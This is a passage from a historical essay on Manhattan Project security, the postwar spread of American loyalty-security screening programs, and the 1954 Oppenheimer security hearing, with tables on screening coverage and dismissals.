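The project's staff also read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, looking for anything that might reveal the secret. To prevent such stories, they needed help from the Office of Censorship, which ran a voluntary system for the wartime press. In June 1943 it asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium or a list of related subjects. Groves understandably had doubts about the plan, since every editor in the country could tell from the list what the government was interested in. Editors mostly complied, but there were slips. Late that year, Tennessee newspapers quoted an official who said the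 Oak Ridge works was secretly making a weapon that might end the war.

Reading a family's letters was much more intrusive than asking an editor to leave out a word. But all of these people were outside the project, and most had no way of knowing why the Army was interested in them.

### The Berkeley Radiation Laboratory

By February 1943 the FBI and the Army's Western Defense Command knew that the Soviet Union was getting information from the Radiation Laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. In October 1942, a Communist Party leader had advised a party member at the laboratory to keep his job so that he could learn about the secret work. He and others passed information to party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco.

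The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could, gave them harmless duties and kept them under observation. This was convenient because prosecution would have been difficult. Two of the suspects were Steve Nelson, a local Communist leader, and Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at the laboratory. An FBI memo quoted in Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Ten* says that nobody prosecuted them for espionage, apparently because the only evidence came from hidden microphones and wiretaps at Nelson's home.

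Rossi Lomanitz was one of the young physicists who lost their places. He had studied under Oppenheimer, held left-wing views and helped to organize a union at the laboratory. In summer 1943 the laboratory's director wanted to promote him, but within days Lomanitz lost his draft deferment. Oppenheimer asked the Army to let him stay, but it drafted him anyway, and he spent the rest of the war as a soldier.

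The suspicion had some basis, since Lomanitz was probably the employee whom the party leader had advised to keep his job. But prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he had no hearing to answer the accusation. The draft let the Army punish or at least remove a suspect without showing anyone its evidence.

Officers used the same method in Chicago. After the FBI discovered that a Soviet agent had contacts at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Army called one of the dismissed employees to active duty and sent him to northern Canada. Continued surveillance stopped a real leak in his case, because investigators found highly classified material in his baggage. The Army then moved him to the Pacific.

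The union at Berkeley, the Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists and Technicians, could legally try to organize the workplace, but security officers worried that it gave Communists a way into the laboratory. In August 1943 Oppenheimer told them that a friend had acted as a go-between for employees and Soviet representatives, and that a union official had recruited the friend. This made the union look more dangerous. That fall the government persuaded national labor leaders to stop the organizing drive, so people who had joined only for better pay and conditions also lost their union.

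Oppenheimer at first refused to name the friend, but identified him as Haakon Chevalier when Groves ordered him to. Chevalier taught Romance languages at the university and did not work on the project. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the university soon dismissed Chevalier, but it now seems unlikely that he had passed on any secrets.

The official version of another Berkeley case is also open to doubt. In 1944 the laboratory fired a leading scientist for allegedly giving information to officials at the Soviet consulate. The description fits Martin Kamen, who co-discovered carbon-14. He denied spying and later won a libel suit against a newspaper company over the accusation.

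### Why Groves cleared Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer would have failed an ordinary loyalty check. He gave money to Communist-supported causes until spring 1942, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former party members. He had only an interim clearance when Groves chose him to run Los Alamos.

The Berkeley investigation raised the question again. On June 29, 1943, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who led it, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Pash suggested that the Army could replace him immediately or train a deputy to take over. But he recommended telling Oppenheimer how much the government knew and relying on his ambition to keep him cooperative. Two counterintelligence agents would watch him while pretending to protect him from Axis assassins.

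In July, after visiting Los Alamos, Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer without delay, whatever information they had about him, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Groves thought Oppenheimer was basically loyal, but he explained four years later that no agency responsible only for security would have cleared him.

The surveillance of Oppenheimer continued after he was cleared. Lansdale later testified that his men opened Oppenheimer's mail and followed him whenever he left the project. Their reports stayed in Oppenheimer's file and came up at his security hearing in 1954.

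Groves's decision to clear Oppenheimer looks right in hindsight. Oppenheimer led the laboratory to a working bomb in just over two years, and there is no good public evidence that he was a spy. But one success doesn't show that a project director can reliably spot spies. Such judgments also depended on how useful a person was. Lomanitz and Oppenheimer both had Communist associations, but Lomanitz was a young physicist the Army thought it could replace.

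### What stayed secret, and what it cost

Germany and Japan seem to have learned almost nothing about the project. It found no Axis espionage during the war, and DVIDS's *CIC Detachment Activates for Manhattan Project (18 DEC 1943)*, an Army history article, says that neither country knew about the bomb until August 1945. German scientists' reaction to Hiroshima supports this. The British were secretly recording ten of them in captivity, and several at first refused to believe the news.

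It's harder to say how much credit Groves's agents deserve. The FBI had broken up Germany's main spy ring in the United States in 1941, before the Army took over the project, so Germany had few people left to send. That made the secret much easier to keep from Germany than from a country with hundreds of sympathizers.

Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and others gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb's design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American one. Project officials had wrongly written in their secret history that quick action stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out.

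These spies worked at Los Alamos, which controlled daily life more strictly than any other site. The controls might still have prevented other leaks, and Los Alamos had the secrets most worth stealing. But reading letters won't catch a spy who hands over his notes in person. The colloquium may also have helped the spies, since Fuchs and Hall were both scientists and could hear about problems beyond their own work. Groves had reason to worry about its risks, though the bomb would probably have taken longer without it.

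Investigators had more success when they watched the people seeking the project's secrets. They uncovered the cases in Berkeley and Chicago by watching Communist Party leaders and a Soviet agent. This fits later evidence that counterintelligence often catches spies through their foreign contacts.

Compartmentalization probably delayed the bomb, but nobody knows by how much. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier, which would have been early 1944. He said scientists had not realized they could make enough uranium-235 for a weapon, because the people who knew different parts of the answer were in different compartments.

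Szilard was a biased witness, because he had argued with Groves for years and Groves had agents follow him. Most of the delay he described also came before the Army took over, since the government had already decided to produce uranium-235 by the time Groves arrived in September 1942. If Szilard was right, the civilian committees' milder rules caused much of that delay.

Other scientists had similar complaints, though. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after about a month because he found the security policy depressing. He compared working under it to doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back". Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, suggested in December 1942 that more senior people should be free of the restrictions. James Franck, another physicist in Chicago, accepted after the war that the Army had needed to be strict, but thought it had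 wasted talent and time.

Groves believed that compartments made people more efficient by keeping them on their own tasks. This is plausible for a factory where thousands of workers do fixed jobs, but much less convincing for research, where nobody can be sure in advance which facts a scientist will need. Groves let Los Alamos depart from compartmentalization, which suggests he saw the difference.

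### Powers that depended on the war

A peacetime project could copy much of this system, but some of its harshest measures relied on the war.

| Measure | What made it possible | Without a war |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances, badges and compartments | Government control of secret work | Available |
| Drafting suspects | Conscription | The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973 |
| Reading employees' mail | Military control of the site and residents' acceptance | Employees might agree, but the people who write to them would not have |
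| Restrictions on travel | A military post, and the threat of the draft for men who left | A contract could set limits, but employees could quit more easily |
| Keeping stories out of the press | Editors' cooperation with a wartime office | Editors could simply refuse |
| Wiretaps and hidden microphones | Approval by officials, without a court order | Investigators would generally need a court order |

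Even in wartime, the legal basis for censoring mail inside the United States was weak. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that the Army had to present the censorship as voluntary for residents. The project also relied heavily on patriotism, according to its own history. Most employees didn't know what they were making, so security officers had to appeal to their loyalty to the soldiers at the front.

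The government reconsidered mail censorship a few years later. Eyewitness accounts of a nuclear test in the Pacific had appeared in newspapers in fall 1952, after members of the test force described it in letters home. In *Censorship at Forthcoming Operation* (1953), the Atomic Energy Commission's security director considered whether to read the mail at the next tests. Military rules still allowed peacetime censorship, but only if the president or the defense secretary ordered it. The armed forces had not censored personal mail since the Second World War, even for troops fighting in Korea.

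He recommended against it. Censors couldn't stop people from talking once they got home, and the agency's information staff doubted that the press would agree to keep quiet again. Los Alamos scientists also warned that it was getting hard to find people for the tests, which kept many of them away from their families for half the year. More irritations, they said, would drive people out. Instead, the test force would have to pass an open-book exam on what they could write home about, and anyone who scored less than 100% would have to retake it.

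## How did security screening spread beyond the atomic project?

The Army handed the atomic project to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, at the start of 1947. Most of the censors and undercover agents left when the war ended, but Congress had already made the project's practice of investigating people's friends and opinions part of peacetime law. Within ten years the federal government was also screening postal workers, longshoremen and Americans working at the United Nations, few of whom would ever have access to atomic secrets.

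### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which President Truman signed that August, Congress created a new category of secret called Restricted Data. It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it, unless the Atomic Energy Commission decided it was safe to publish. A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes this as a continuation of the Manhattan Project's rigid controls.

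The Moynihan Commission's *A Culture of Secrecy*, part of a 1997 report to Congress, calls such information "born classified" because no official has to classify it. Even a bomb design that a physicist worked out at home would have been a government secret.

The FBI had to report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before the Commission hired them or let them see Restricted Data under a contract. The Commission could hire first in an emergency, and veterans of the Manhattan Project could keep working while the FBI investigated them. During the war, Groves had decided for himself how much a scientist's Communist friends mattered. The Commission could still overlook an unfavorable report, but it now had to keep a committee of Congress "fully and currently informed", so its members had to be ready to defend their decision.

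This program covered about 80,000 people by 1956, according to a New York City bar association report cited in *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961). The Commission's San Francisco office handled about 700 doubtful cases in roughly the three years to mid-1953. Only 56 reached a formal hearing, of which 18 had ended in refusal and eight were still undecided. Refusals are a poor measure of the program's effect because they leave out anyone who gave up before a hearing.

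### Truman's loyalty order

On March 21, 1947, Truman ordered a loyalty investigation of every civilian entering the executive branch. Agencies also had to send the names of all their existing employees to the FBI. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 9835* lists the files investigators had to consult, including those of the FBI, military intelligence, local police and the House Committee on Un-American Activities (HUAC), which had been hunting Communists since 1938. Investigators also contacted schools and former employers.

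Screening did not depend on whether someone handled secrets. One postal worker faced charges that included owning "Communist literature and art", according to the American Social History Project's *A Postal Worker Testifies Before the Loyalty-Security Program*.

Loyalty boards could consider an employee's membership in, or "sympathetic association" with, any organization that the attorney general had listed as subversive. By March 1948 the attorney general had listed 71 organizations and 11 schools without a hearing. Some were well-established Communist fronts, but the Moynihan Commission considered others doubtful cases, such as the Dante Alighieri Society and what may have been a group for veterans of the Russo-Japanese War.

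Accused employees got a hearing, with written charges, a lawyer and a right of appeal. But the FBI could withhold the names of its informants, and Rackow writes that board members often didn't know who had made the original complaint either. It's hard to rebut a claim about your opinions if you don't know who made it or whether that person has a grudge.

Time's *Some Were Disloyal* reported an early tally from the attorney general, in which the government had found 2,110,521 employees loyal and investigated 6,344 others further. Of those, 883 resigned before a hearing, 44 turned out to share a name with someone else, and boards judged 59 disloyal, or about one in 36,000 of everyone checked. By the time the program ended in 1953, it had made more than four million checks and, by the usual count, removed about 560 people or refused them jobs for disloyalty. Thousands more resigned or withdrew.

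These figures don't measure how many spies the program caught, because the boards judged loyalty and didn't have to establish that anyone had passed on a secret. Resignation isn't proof of guilt either, since some people may have left quietly to avoid a hearing about their friends.

### Students, engineers and longshoremen

Hans Freistadt was a physics graduate student at the University of North Carolina with a $1,600 fellowship from the Atomic Energy Commission. On May 12, 1949, a congressman accused him of being a Communist, and Freistadt admitted it. The Commission explained that it checked fellows' loyalty only if they would use Restricted Data, and Freistadt did not use any. The Harvard Crimson's *Communist Grad Student Freistadt Fired from UNC Teaching Position* describes how the accusation led the university to fire him from his teaching job.

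David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, told Congress that he would keep a Communist in school at the government's expense, Time reported. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney instead proposed to bar any fellow if there were reasonable grounds to believe them disloyal, based on an FBI report about their "character, associations, and loyalty", according to FAS. The reasonable-grounds test came from Truman's order and the test of character, associations, and loyalty came from the Atomic Energy Act, so by 1949 the wording of two existing programs was already being reused for a third. Congress went on to require FBI investigations of all the Commission's fellows, including those who did no secret work.

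The Commission's scientific advisers unanimously objected. In a statement that survives with correspondence from the Atomic Energy Commission (1950), they pointed out that a fellow had no privileged access to secrets and would face a full check before taking a government job. At worst, they argued, the government would waste a little money training someone it couldn't employ, which was less than it would cost to investigate every candidate. They also worried about federal agents asking questions among groups of friends at colleges, and about extending "counterespionage methods to those of college age". A copy of the statement went to Dwight Eisenhower, then president of Columbia University.

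FAS recommended that the Commission give up fellowships for people who didn't need access to secrets. That would have kept the FBI away from researchers doing unclassified work, but they would have lost their funding. The head of the Commission's biology and medicine division later called the loss of its fellowships a severe blow and attributed the loss to the difficulty of certifying applicants' loyalty.

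Outside government employment, security screening spread most widely through defense contracts. The military's industrial program covered nearly three million people by 1956. William Greene, an engineer who helped run a company that built flight simulators, lost his clearance in 1953 because of associations, including those of his former wife. The company had no work for him without a clearance, and his pay fell from $18,000 a year to $4,400 when he became a draftsman.

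Soon after the Korean War began in 1950, a separate program extended screening to seamen and longshoremen. The Coast Guard screened about 800,000 of them, and historians estimate that roughly 3,000 lost their work. Few of those screened had secrets to give away, so the purpose of screening had shifted from protecting secrets to mainly preventing sabotage.

### Eisenhower's order

On April 27, 1953, President Eisenhower replaced Truman's program with *Executive Order 10450* (Eisenhower, 1953), which required federal employees to be "reliable, trustworthy, of good conduct and character", as well as completely loyal. The new grounds for removal included habitual drunkenness, drug addiction, mental illness, lying on official forms and "sexual perversion". Rackow adds that the order let every agency suspend employees summarily and abolished the central board that had heard appeals.

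A scientists' committee quoted by the American Institute of Physics hoped that the new program would reduce confusion and perhaps stop the growth of congressional investigations. Replacing "loyalty" with "security" could also have been kinder to employees, because an agency could now remove a heavy drinker from secret work without calling him a traitor. But the administration counted everyone in a single total of "security risks", and Republican politicians talked about that total as if it were a count of Communists.

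In January 1954 Eisenhower told Congress that more than 2,200 employees had gone under the new standards. Reporters spent weeks asking how many were disloyal. The head of the Civil Service Commission eventually released this breakdown for May 27 to December 31, 1953:

| Information in the employee's file | Number who resigned or lost their jobs |
|---|---|
| Subversive associations or memberships | 429 |
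| "Sex perversion" | 207 |
| Felonies and misdemeanors | 636 |
| Other | 1,455 |
| Total | 2,727 |

Fewer than one in six had subversive information in their files. The official who released the figures couldn't say whether any of the 429 was a Communist, or how many people had resigned without knowing what their files contained. The Air Force's chief security officer said he would bet that up to 95% of his service's cases were ordinary dismissals for unsuitability. The total later reached 8,008, of which 5,912 had nothing to do with loyalty, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program*.

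The government had started removing gay employees before Eisenhower's order. In February 1950 the State Department told senators that it had let 91 people go, most of them because officials thought they were gay. The order gave every agency a written basis for doing the same. According to a declassified NSA memo, the agency gave polygraph interviews to 1,147 of its employees and dismissed 111 or let them resign, 67 of them on sexual grounds. OutHistory's *U.S. President Truman Creates Loyalty-Security Program* reports that thousands of gay, lesbian and bisexual people lost federal jobs in the 1950s and 1960s.

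Officials argued that a foreign spy could blackmail an employee who was hiding his sexuality. A Senate inquiry in 1950 relied on one main example, an Austrian officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. Blackmail was a conceivable danger, but the policy of firing gay employees made it worse, because an employee who would lose his job if exposed had a stronger reason to give in. The policy also gave investigators a reason to ask his friends and roommates about his private life.

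### Was one worker in five under some kind of test?

Ralph Brown, a Yale law professor, estimated in his 1958 book *Loyalty and Security* that about 13.5 million people, roughly one US worker in five, faced some loyalty or security test. The size of the federal programs provides a rough check on this estimate. Most of the figures below come from the bar association report. The armed forces figure follows from Brown's *The Operation of Personnel Security Programs* (1955), which counts 2.4 million civilian employees and says the armed forces had a million more than that.

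| Federal program | People covered in the mid-1950s |
|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission and its contractors | about 80,000 |
| Federal civilian employees | 2.3 million |
| Defense contractors' employees | nearly 3 million |
| Seamen and longshoremen | about 800,000 |
| Americans at international organizations | over 3,000 |
| Armed forces | about 3.4 million |

These add up to about 9.6 million people, or one in seven of a labor force of about 65 million. Brown's estimate of one in five requires about four million more. That seems plausible, because state and local governments employed more people than that and many of them, including teachers, had to sign loyalty oaths.

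Brown's estimate therefore looks about right, but it covers very different experiences. Some people only signed an oath, which takes a minute, while a full investigation could involve a person's neighbors and leave a permanent file. Someone who moved from a shipyard to a defense plant might also be counted in two programs. The atomic program accounts for less than 1% of the 9.6 million.

### Four kinds of spread

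Screening spread most visibly by covering more people. In the fellowship program, for example, Congress took the check it had designed for people with access to atomic secrets and applied it to students who had no such access.

The criteria for removing people can also loosen while the same people stay under review. In 1947 a board needed reasonable grounds to believe that an employee was disloyal. Truman (1951), in *Executive Order 10241*, lowered this to "a reasonable doubt" about the person's loyalty. From 1953, employing the person had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". An employee whom a board thought 10% likely to be disloyal would probably have kept his job under the 1947 wording but could easily have lost it under the later ones.

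This happened to John Service, a diplomat who specialized in China. The State Department cleared him in 1945, 1946, 1947 and 1949. The Loyalty Review Board then reopened his case and found reasonable doubt under the 1951 standard, and the department dismissed him.

Officials elsewhere also adopted these screening methods. Los Angeles County's supervisors started their own loyalty checks for 20,000 employees on April 1, 1947, eleven days after Truman's order. KCET's *If We Remain Silent* reports that the county later fired 17 people on one day for refusing to sign its oath. The attorney general's list spread even further. Private employers consulted it, and the State Department used it to deny passports. From 1952, Congress required tenants in federally funded public housing to certify that they didn't belong to any organization on the list, even though being a tenant involved no government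 job or access to secrets.

Agencies could later use loyalty files for other purposes. Truman's order set up a central index of everyone whose loyalty any agency had investigated since September 1939, and agencies kept the underlying reports. Section 4 of Eisenhower's order, reproduced in LGBT Purge Fund (2025), required agencies to review the case of every employee who had already had a full loyalty investigation, and to decide it again if the earlier decision hadn't used an equivalent standard. A neighbor's remark about an employee's drinking or male companion, made to an investigator looking for Communists in 1948, could end that employee's career in 1953.

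Members of Congress wanted the files too. On March 1, 1948, the House Un-American Activities Committee (HUAC) attacked Edward Condon, the physicist who had left Los Alamos over its security rules and now ran the National Bureau of Standards (Wang 2001, *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty*). Truman refused to hand over Condon's loyalty file. Without it the committee dropped its investigation, and the Atomic Energy Commission renewed his clearance that July, according to AAI's *Immunology and Culture*. HUAC tried again in 1952, after he had moved to a private company. He regained a clearance in 1954, but officials withdrew it during that fall's election campaign.

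Condon's case suggests that officials can protect someone by refusing to share their file, but only for as long as they are willing to refuse. It also shows how politicians can end up fighting over a clearance, which is supposed to be a decision about access to secrets.

### Did the atomic bomb cause the spread?

The argument that the atomic bomb caused security screening to spread starts with Igor Gouzenko, a code clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. He defected in September 1945 with papers exposing a spy ring that included Alan Nunn May, a British nuclear physicist. The news came out in February 1946, while Congress was debating an atomic energy bill. Legislators changed the title of the bill's section on secrecy from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The commission that designed Truman's loyalty program also used the Canadian government's findings as evidence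 that spies could recruit civil servants through Communist groups.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, Klaus Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and the FBI arrested Julius and Ethel Rosenberg that summer. According to the Nuclear Museum, these events intensified public fear of Communism, and by 1950 roughly 10% of American scientists and engineers had to make loyalty pledges to keep their clearances.

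Groves exaggerated when he said in 1954 that, before the bomb, the Army as a whole hadn't dealt with security and had hardly known the subject existed. The Moynihan Commission, which quotes him, also records that wartime regulations let the secretaries of war and the Navy summarily remove employees they considered security risks. But he was probably right that the bomb made security matter to officials who had ignored it.

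Loyalty tests for civil servants are much older than the bomb, however. The Moynihan Commission's *Loyalty* traces the modern version to April 1917, when President Wilson let the government exclude people whose loyalty was in doubt. According to Rackow, officials had carried out 2,672 loyalty investigations and dismissed 660 people by the end of 1918. The Hatch Act of 1939 banned federal employees from belonging to parties that advocated overthrowing the government, and the Smith Act of 1940 made advocating a violent overthrow a crime. During the war, HUAC's chairman, Martin Dies, gave the attorney general a list of 1,121 allegedly disloyal people, of whom agencies dismissed two.

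Truman's order also points to these older laws. It cited the Civil Service Act of 1883 and the Hatch Act as his authority, and its central index covered loyalty investigations going back to 1939. It didn't mention atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission had been running for less than three months, which gave it little time to serve as a model. The more obvious models were the wartime rules of the Civil Service Commission, which had been rejecting applicants whose loyalty was in "reasonable doubt" since 1942.

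Party politics explains the timing better. Truman appointed the commission that designed the program in November 1946, within weeks of the Republicans winning both houses of Congress. By most accounts, including EBSCO's, his administration didn't consider Communist subversion a major problem but felt it had to respond. Secret intelligence probably mattered less. In December 1946 an Army codebreaker read a Soviet message naming scientists at Los Alamos, but very few officials knew, and the Army may never have told Truman.

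The Fuchs and Rosenberg cases came too late to explain the 1947 order. They could have contributed to what followed, including a law of August 1950 that let the Atomic Energy Commission and ten other sensitive agencies suspend employees summarily. Eisenhower's order extended that power to the whole government, so this rule did spread from agencies with secrets to agencies without them. But Rackow attributes the 1950 law to conservative pressure and the Korean War. He says that by 1952 every newspaper reader had learned names such as Alger Hiss and Harry Dexter White. The people he lists were accused in cases outside the atomic project.

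This evidence only partly supports the claim that security screening spread from the atomic project. The Atomic Energy Act and the checks on the Commission's fellows grew out of the Manhattan Project. The larger programs for federal employees had separate origins and would probably have appeared in some form without the bomb. The bomb could still have made them harsher, because a single missed spy could now do more damage, but historians can't determine how much harsher.

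Rackow's emphasis on party politics partly reflects his choice of subject, since he studied federal civil servants and set aside the atomic and industrial programs. The Moynihan Commission gives the bomb more weight, attributing the new clearance procedures to both the bomb's impact and growing fear of Communism. Senator Moynihan thought that loyalty and secrecy regulations accumulated gradually, as other regulations do, and that the conflict with Communism magnified them (Issues in Science and Technology's *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*). Gradual accumulation seems a better description than the expansion of a single program, because Congress and presidents kept adding programs without removing the old ones.

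### Britain had atomic spies too

Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947, and some of the worst atomic spies worked in its atomic program. They included Nunn May and Fuchs. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist at Britain's main atomic laboratory, also disappeared to the Soviet Union in September 1950. If atomic secrets and spies were enough to produce mass loyalty screening, Britain should have had it too.

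In March 1948 Prime Minister Clement Attlee announced that the government would remove Communists and fascists from work vital to the security of the state. The purge procedure, as it became known, applied to sensitive posts across the civil service. Officials moved most of the people they identified to non-secret government jobs and dismissed only about 25 in the first decade or so.

At first British officials mostly checked names against the Security Service's records, a method that had repeatedly cleared Fuchs. After he was exposed, American officials pressed for stricter checks because they were reluctant to share atomic information without them. In 1952 Britain introduced positive vetting, which meant actively investigating a person's background, for people with regular access to the most sensitive secrets, including atomic ones. It initially covered thousands of posts, compared with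 the millions covered by screening in the United States. The bomb therefore helped spread vetting from the United States to Britain, but mainly to people with access to secrets.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the United States. British officials did more in secret, and the Security Service checked many people without their knowledge, including BBC staff, so the published figures understate how far British screening went. Britain was also a smaller country, and its Parliament had no equivalent of HUAC with an interest in publishing names. The difference in dismissals is still very large, which suggests that a country's politics strongly influences how widely it extends a security program.

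Britain's restraint seems to have done harm, because stricter vetting would probably have caught Fuchs, given his Communist past. But that is a reason to examine atomic physicists more carefully, which positive vetting did without investigating the loyalty of every clerk.

### What governments reversed, and what stayed

The American programs shrank slowly. A series of Supreme Court decisions from the mid-1950s limited how agencies could use them, especially against people in jobs that didn't affect national security. Eisenhower issued new rules for defense workers in 1960, but an agency head could still decide whether an accused worker could cross-examine a witness. The Workers Defense League complained that this made one official both prosecutor and judge, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Groups Criticize President Eisenhower’s New Security Order for Defense Workers*.

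The last federal dismissal on loyalty grounds came in 1968 (Brown, *Loyalty-Security Programs*, 1986). President Nixon abolished the attorney general's list in 1974. The Civil Service Commission stopped asking applicants about subversive associations, first for nonsensitive jobs and then, in 1977, for sensitive ones. GAO's *Proposals to Resolve Longstanding Problems in Investigations of Federal Employees* (1977) found that laws and court decisions since 1953 had reduced agencies' power to remove people under Eisenhower's order and limited the information investigators could obtain.

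Brown noted that even the Vietnam War hadn't reversed this decline. That is good evidence that such programs can shrink and that not every war revives them. He gave perhaps more credit to Congress and the executive than to the courts, and doubted that judges would prevent similar excesses if relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

Other parts lasted longer. The Civil Service Commission ended its general ban on gay employees in 1975, but they could still have trouble getting clearances until President Clinton prohibited discrimination based on sexual orientation in 1995. A loyalty requirement for National Science Foundation fellows, which came from the same campaign that had caught Freistadt, stayed in federal law until 1988, according to the statute's amendment notes on CustomsMobile. That was 13 years after the Atomic Energy Commission ceased to exist.

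Clinton left Eisenhower's order in force, and in 1997 the Moynihan Commission's *Personnel Security* still described it as the foundation of the clearance system. More than 3.2 million government and contractor employees held clearances in 1993. President Obama revoked the order in January 2017, but investigations of reliability and foreign ties continued under newer rules. The Energy Department, which inherited the atomic weapons program, also kept its separate clearances for Restricted Data. The law behind them, as published by GovInfo, still uses Congress's 1946 wording, which refers to reports on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty".

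## What does the Oppenheimer security hearing show?

On June 29, 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission ended J. Robert Oppenheimer's access to atomic secrets, a day before his clearance was due to expire. Oppenheimer had run Los Alamos during the war and later chaired the Commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists. Unlike most of the postal workers and longshoremen the government screened, he knew some of the country's most important secrets. His case is a very well documented example of officials using a clearance against an insider who disagreed with them, but it can't show how surveillance reaches the public.

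The Commission published a censored transcript that June, and the Department of Energy released the full text sixty years later in *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*. Most of what is known about what officials did behind the scenes comes from FBI records and former staff. An online history of the case, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, collects much of this material. It takes Oppenheimer's side but quotes the documents at length, including ones that make him look bad.

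### Borden's letter and the "blank wall"

On November 7, 1953, William Borden, a lawyer and former executive director of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Borden had studied Oppenheimer's security file for years, and his letter added little to it. The FBI's reviewers found that he had distorted some facts, though they still considered Oppenheimer a serious threat. A security official at the Commission called the allegations a rehash.

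President Eisenhower heard about the letter on December 2, and the next day ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and secret information. Doing nothing would have been politically dangerous. Eisenhower's attorney general had just accused former president Truman of protecting a Soviet spy, and White House staff worried that Senator Joseph McCarthy, known for accusing officials of communism, would say something similar about Eisenhower.

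Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, and Kenneth Nichols, its general manager, hoped that Oppenheimer would resign quietly. On December 21 they showed him a list of charges and gave him less than a day to decide whether to resign. He refused, because resigning would have meant agreeing that he was unfit to serve. Nichols formally suspended his clearance on December 23.

### What Oppenheimer was accused of

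Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's Communist ties from 1938 to 1943, and little of this was new. The Army already knew much of it when Groves cleared him in 1943, and the Commission cleared him again in 1947.

The charges also covered Oppenheimer's conduct after an approach by his friend Haakon Chevalier, whose name he at first withheld from Army security officers. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that Chevalier visited his house in early 1943 and mentioned that George Eltenton, a chemical engineer, had a way to get technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer said he refused immediately. But he waited about eight months to report the conversation, and his account changed over time.

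| When | What Oppenheimer said |
|---|---|
| August 1943, to Army security officers | A go-between, whom he wouldn't name, had approached several people on the project |
| December 1943, to Groves | The go-between was Chevalier |
| 1946, to the FBI | Chevalier had approached only him |
| 1954, under oath | He had made up the 1943 story about several people |

The Atomic Energy Commission (1954) later quoted Oppenheimer as swearing that the 1943 story was a "whole fabrication and tissue of lies". The lawyer questioning him had used those words, and Oppenheimer had agreed to them. His own explanation was that he had been an idiot.

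Nichols thought the 1943 story was probably true. He asked why anyone would invent a lie that made both himself and an innocent friend look worse. It's a reasonable question, and historians still disagree about the answer. Some suspect Oppenheimer was protecting his brother Frank, a physicist and former party member. But when the FBI questioned Chevalier and Eltenton separately on the same day in 1946, both described a single approach, which supports Oppenheimer's later version.

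The last charge was about the hydrogen bomb, a weapon potentially hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. In October 1949 Oppenheimer's committee advised against a crash program to build one, for technical, strategic, political and moral reasons. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to continue. Nichols alleged in his letter that Oppenheimer had kept opposing the bomb, discouraged other scientists from working on it and "definitely slowed down its development".

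Eisenhower told reporters on April 7, 1954, that there had been no delay in developing the hydrogen bomb, although his administration was privately accusing Oppenheimer of causing one. The design that scientists were considering in 1949 turned out to be unworkable, and they did not find a practical one until 1951. More enthusiasm from Oppenheimer could not have made the 1949 design work, though it might have helped them find the practical one sooner.

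### An inquiry that worked like a trial

Under the Commission's rules, the hearing was an inquiry, meant to establish facts and advise the Commission. Gordon Gray, a university president, chaired a board of three with Thomas Morgan, a businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemist. They heard 40 witnesses between April 12 and May 6.

According to *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Strauss picked the board's members largely because he expected them to vote against Oppenheimer. He also hired Roger Robb, a combative trial lawyer, to present the case. Robb spent a week before the hearing going through the files with the board, so its members heard a prosecutor's interpretation of the evidence before the first witness appeared. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not attend those sessions.

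Lloyd Garrison, Oppenheimer's lead lawyer, asked for documents in February, including the minutes of the 1947 clearance decision. Nichols refused. During the hearing, officials declassified papers on the spot so that Robb could question witnesses about them. Witnesses who hadn't seen a document for years then contradicted it and looked dishonest, which was especially damaging because the board was judging Oppenheimer's candor.

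For example, Oppenheimer testified that when the committee met in October 1949, he hadn't known what Glenn Seaborg, an absent member, thought about the hydrogen bomb. Robb then produced a letter in which Seaborg said he couldn't conclude that the United States should not develop it. Oppenheimer had received the letter before the meeting and hadn't mentioned it in his report. He may have concealed Seaborg's view, or forgotten a letter from more than four years earlier. If he had seen the letter again before testifying, the board would have had a better chance of telling which was true.

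Garrison also lacked a security clearance. He was partly responsible, because he had decided in February not to ask for one and changed his mind only on March 26. Nichols said there wasn't enough time to investigate him. But Robb's clearance had taken eight days, and at that speed Garrison would have been cleared more than a week before the hearing opened.

The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. It had already bugged the office where he discussed whether to resign. McMillan's book *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* counts at least 273 wiretap reports that an FBI liaison carried to Strauss or Robb in the first half of 1954. Strauss later thanked the bureau for letting the Commission know Oppenheimer's moves in advance. Listening to the lawyers was the part of the case closest to surveillance of outsiders, since they were private citizens doing their jobs.

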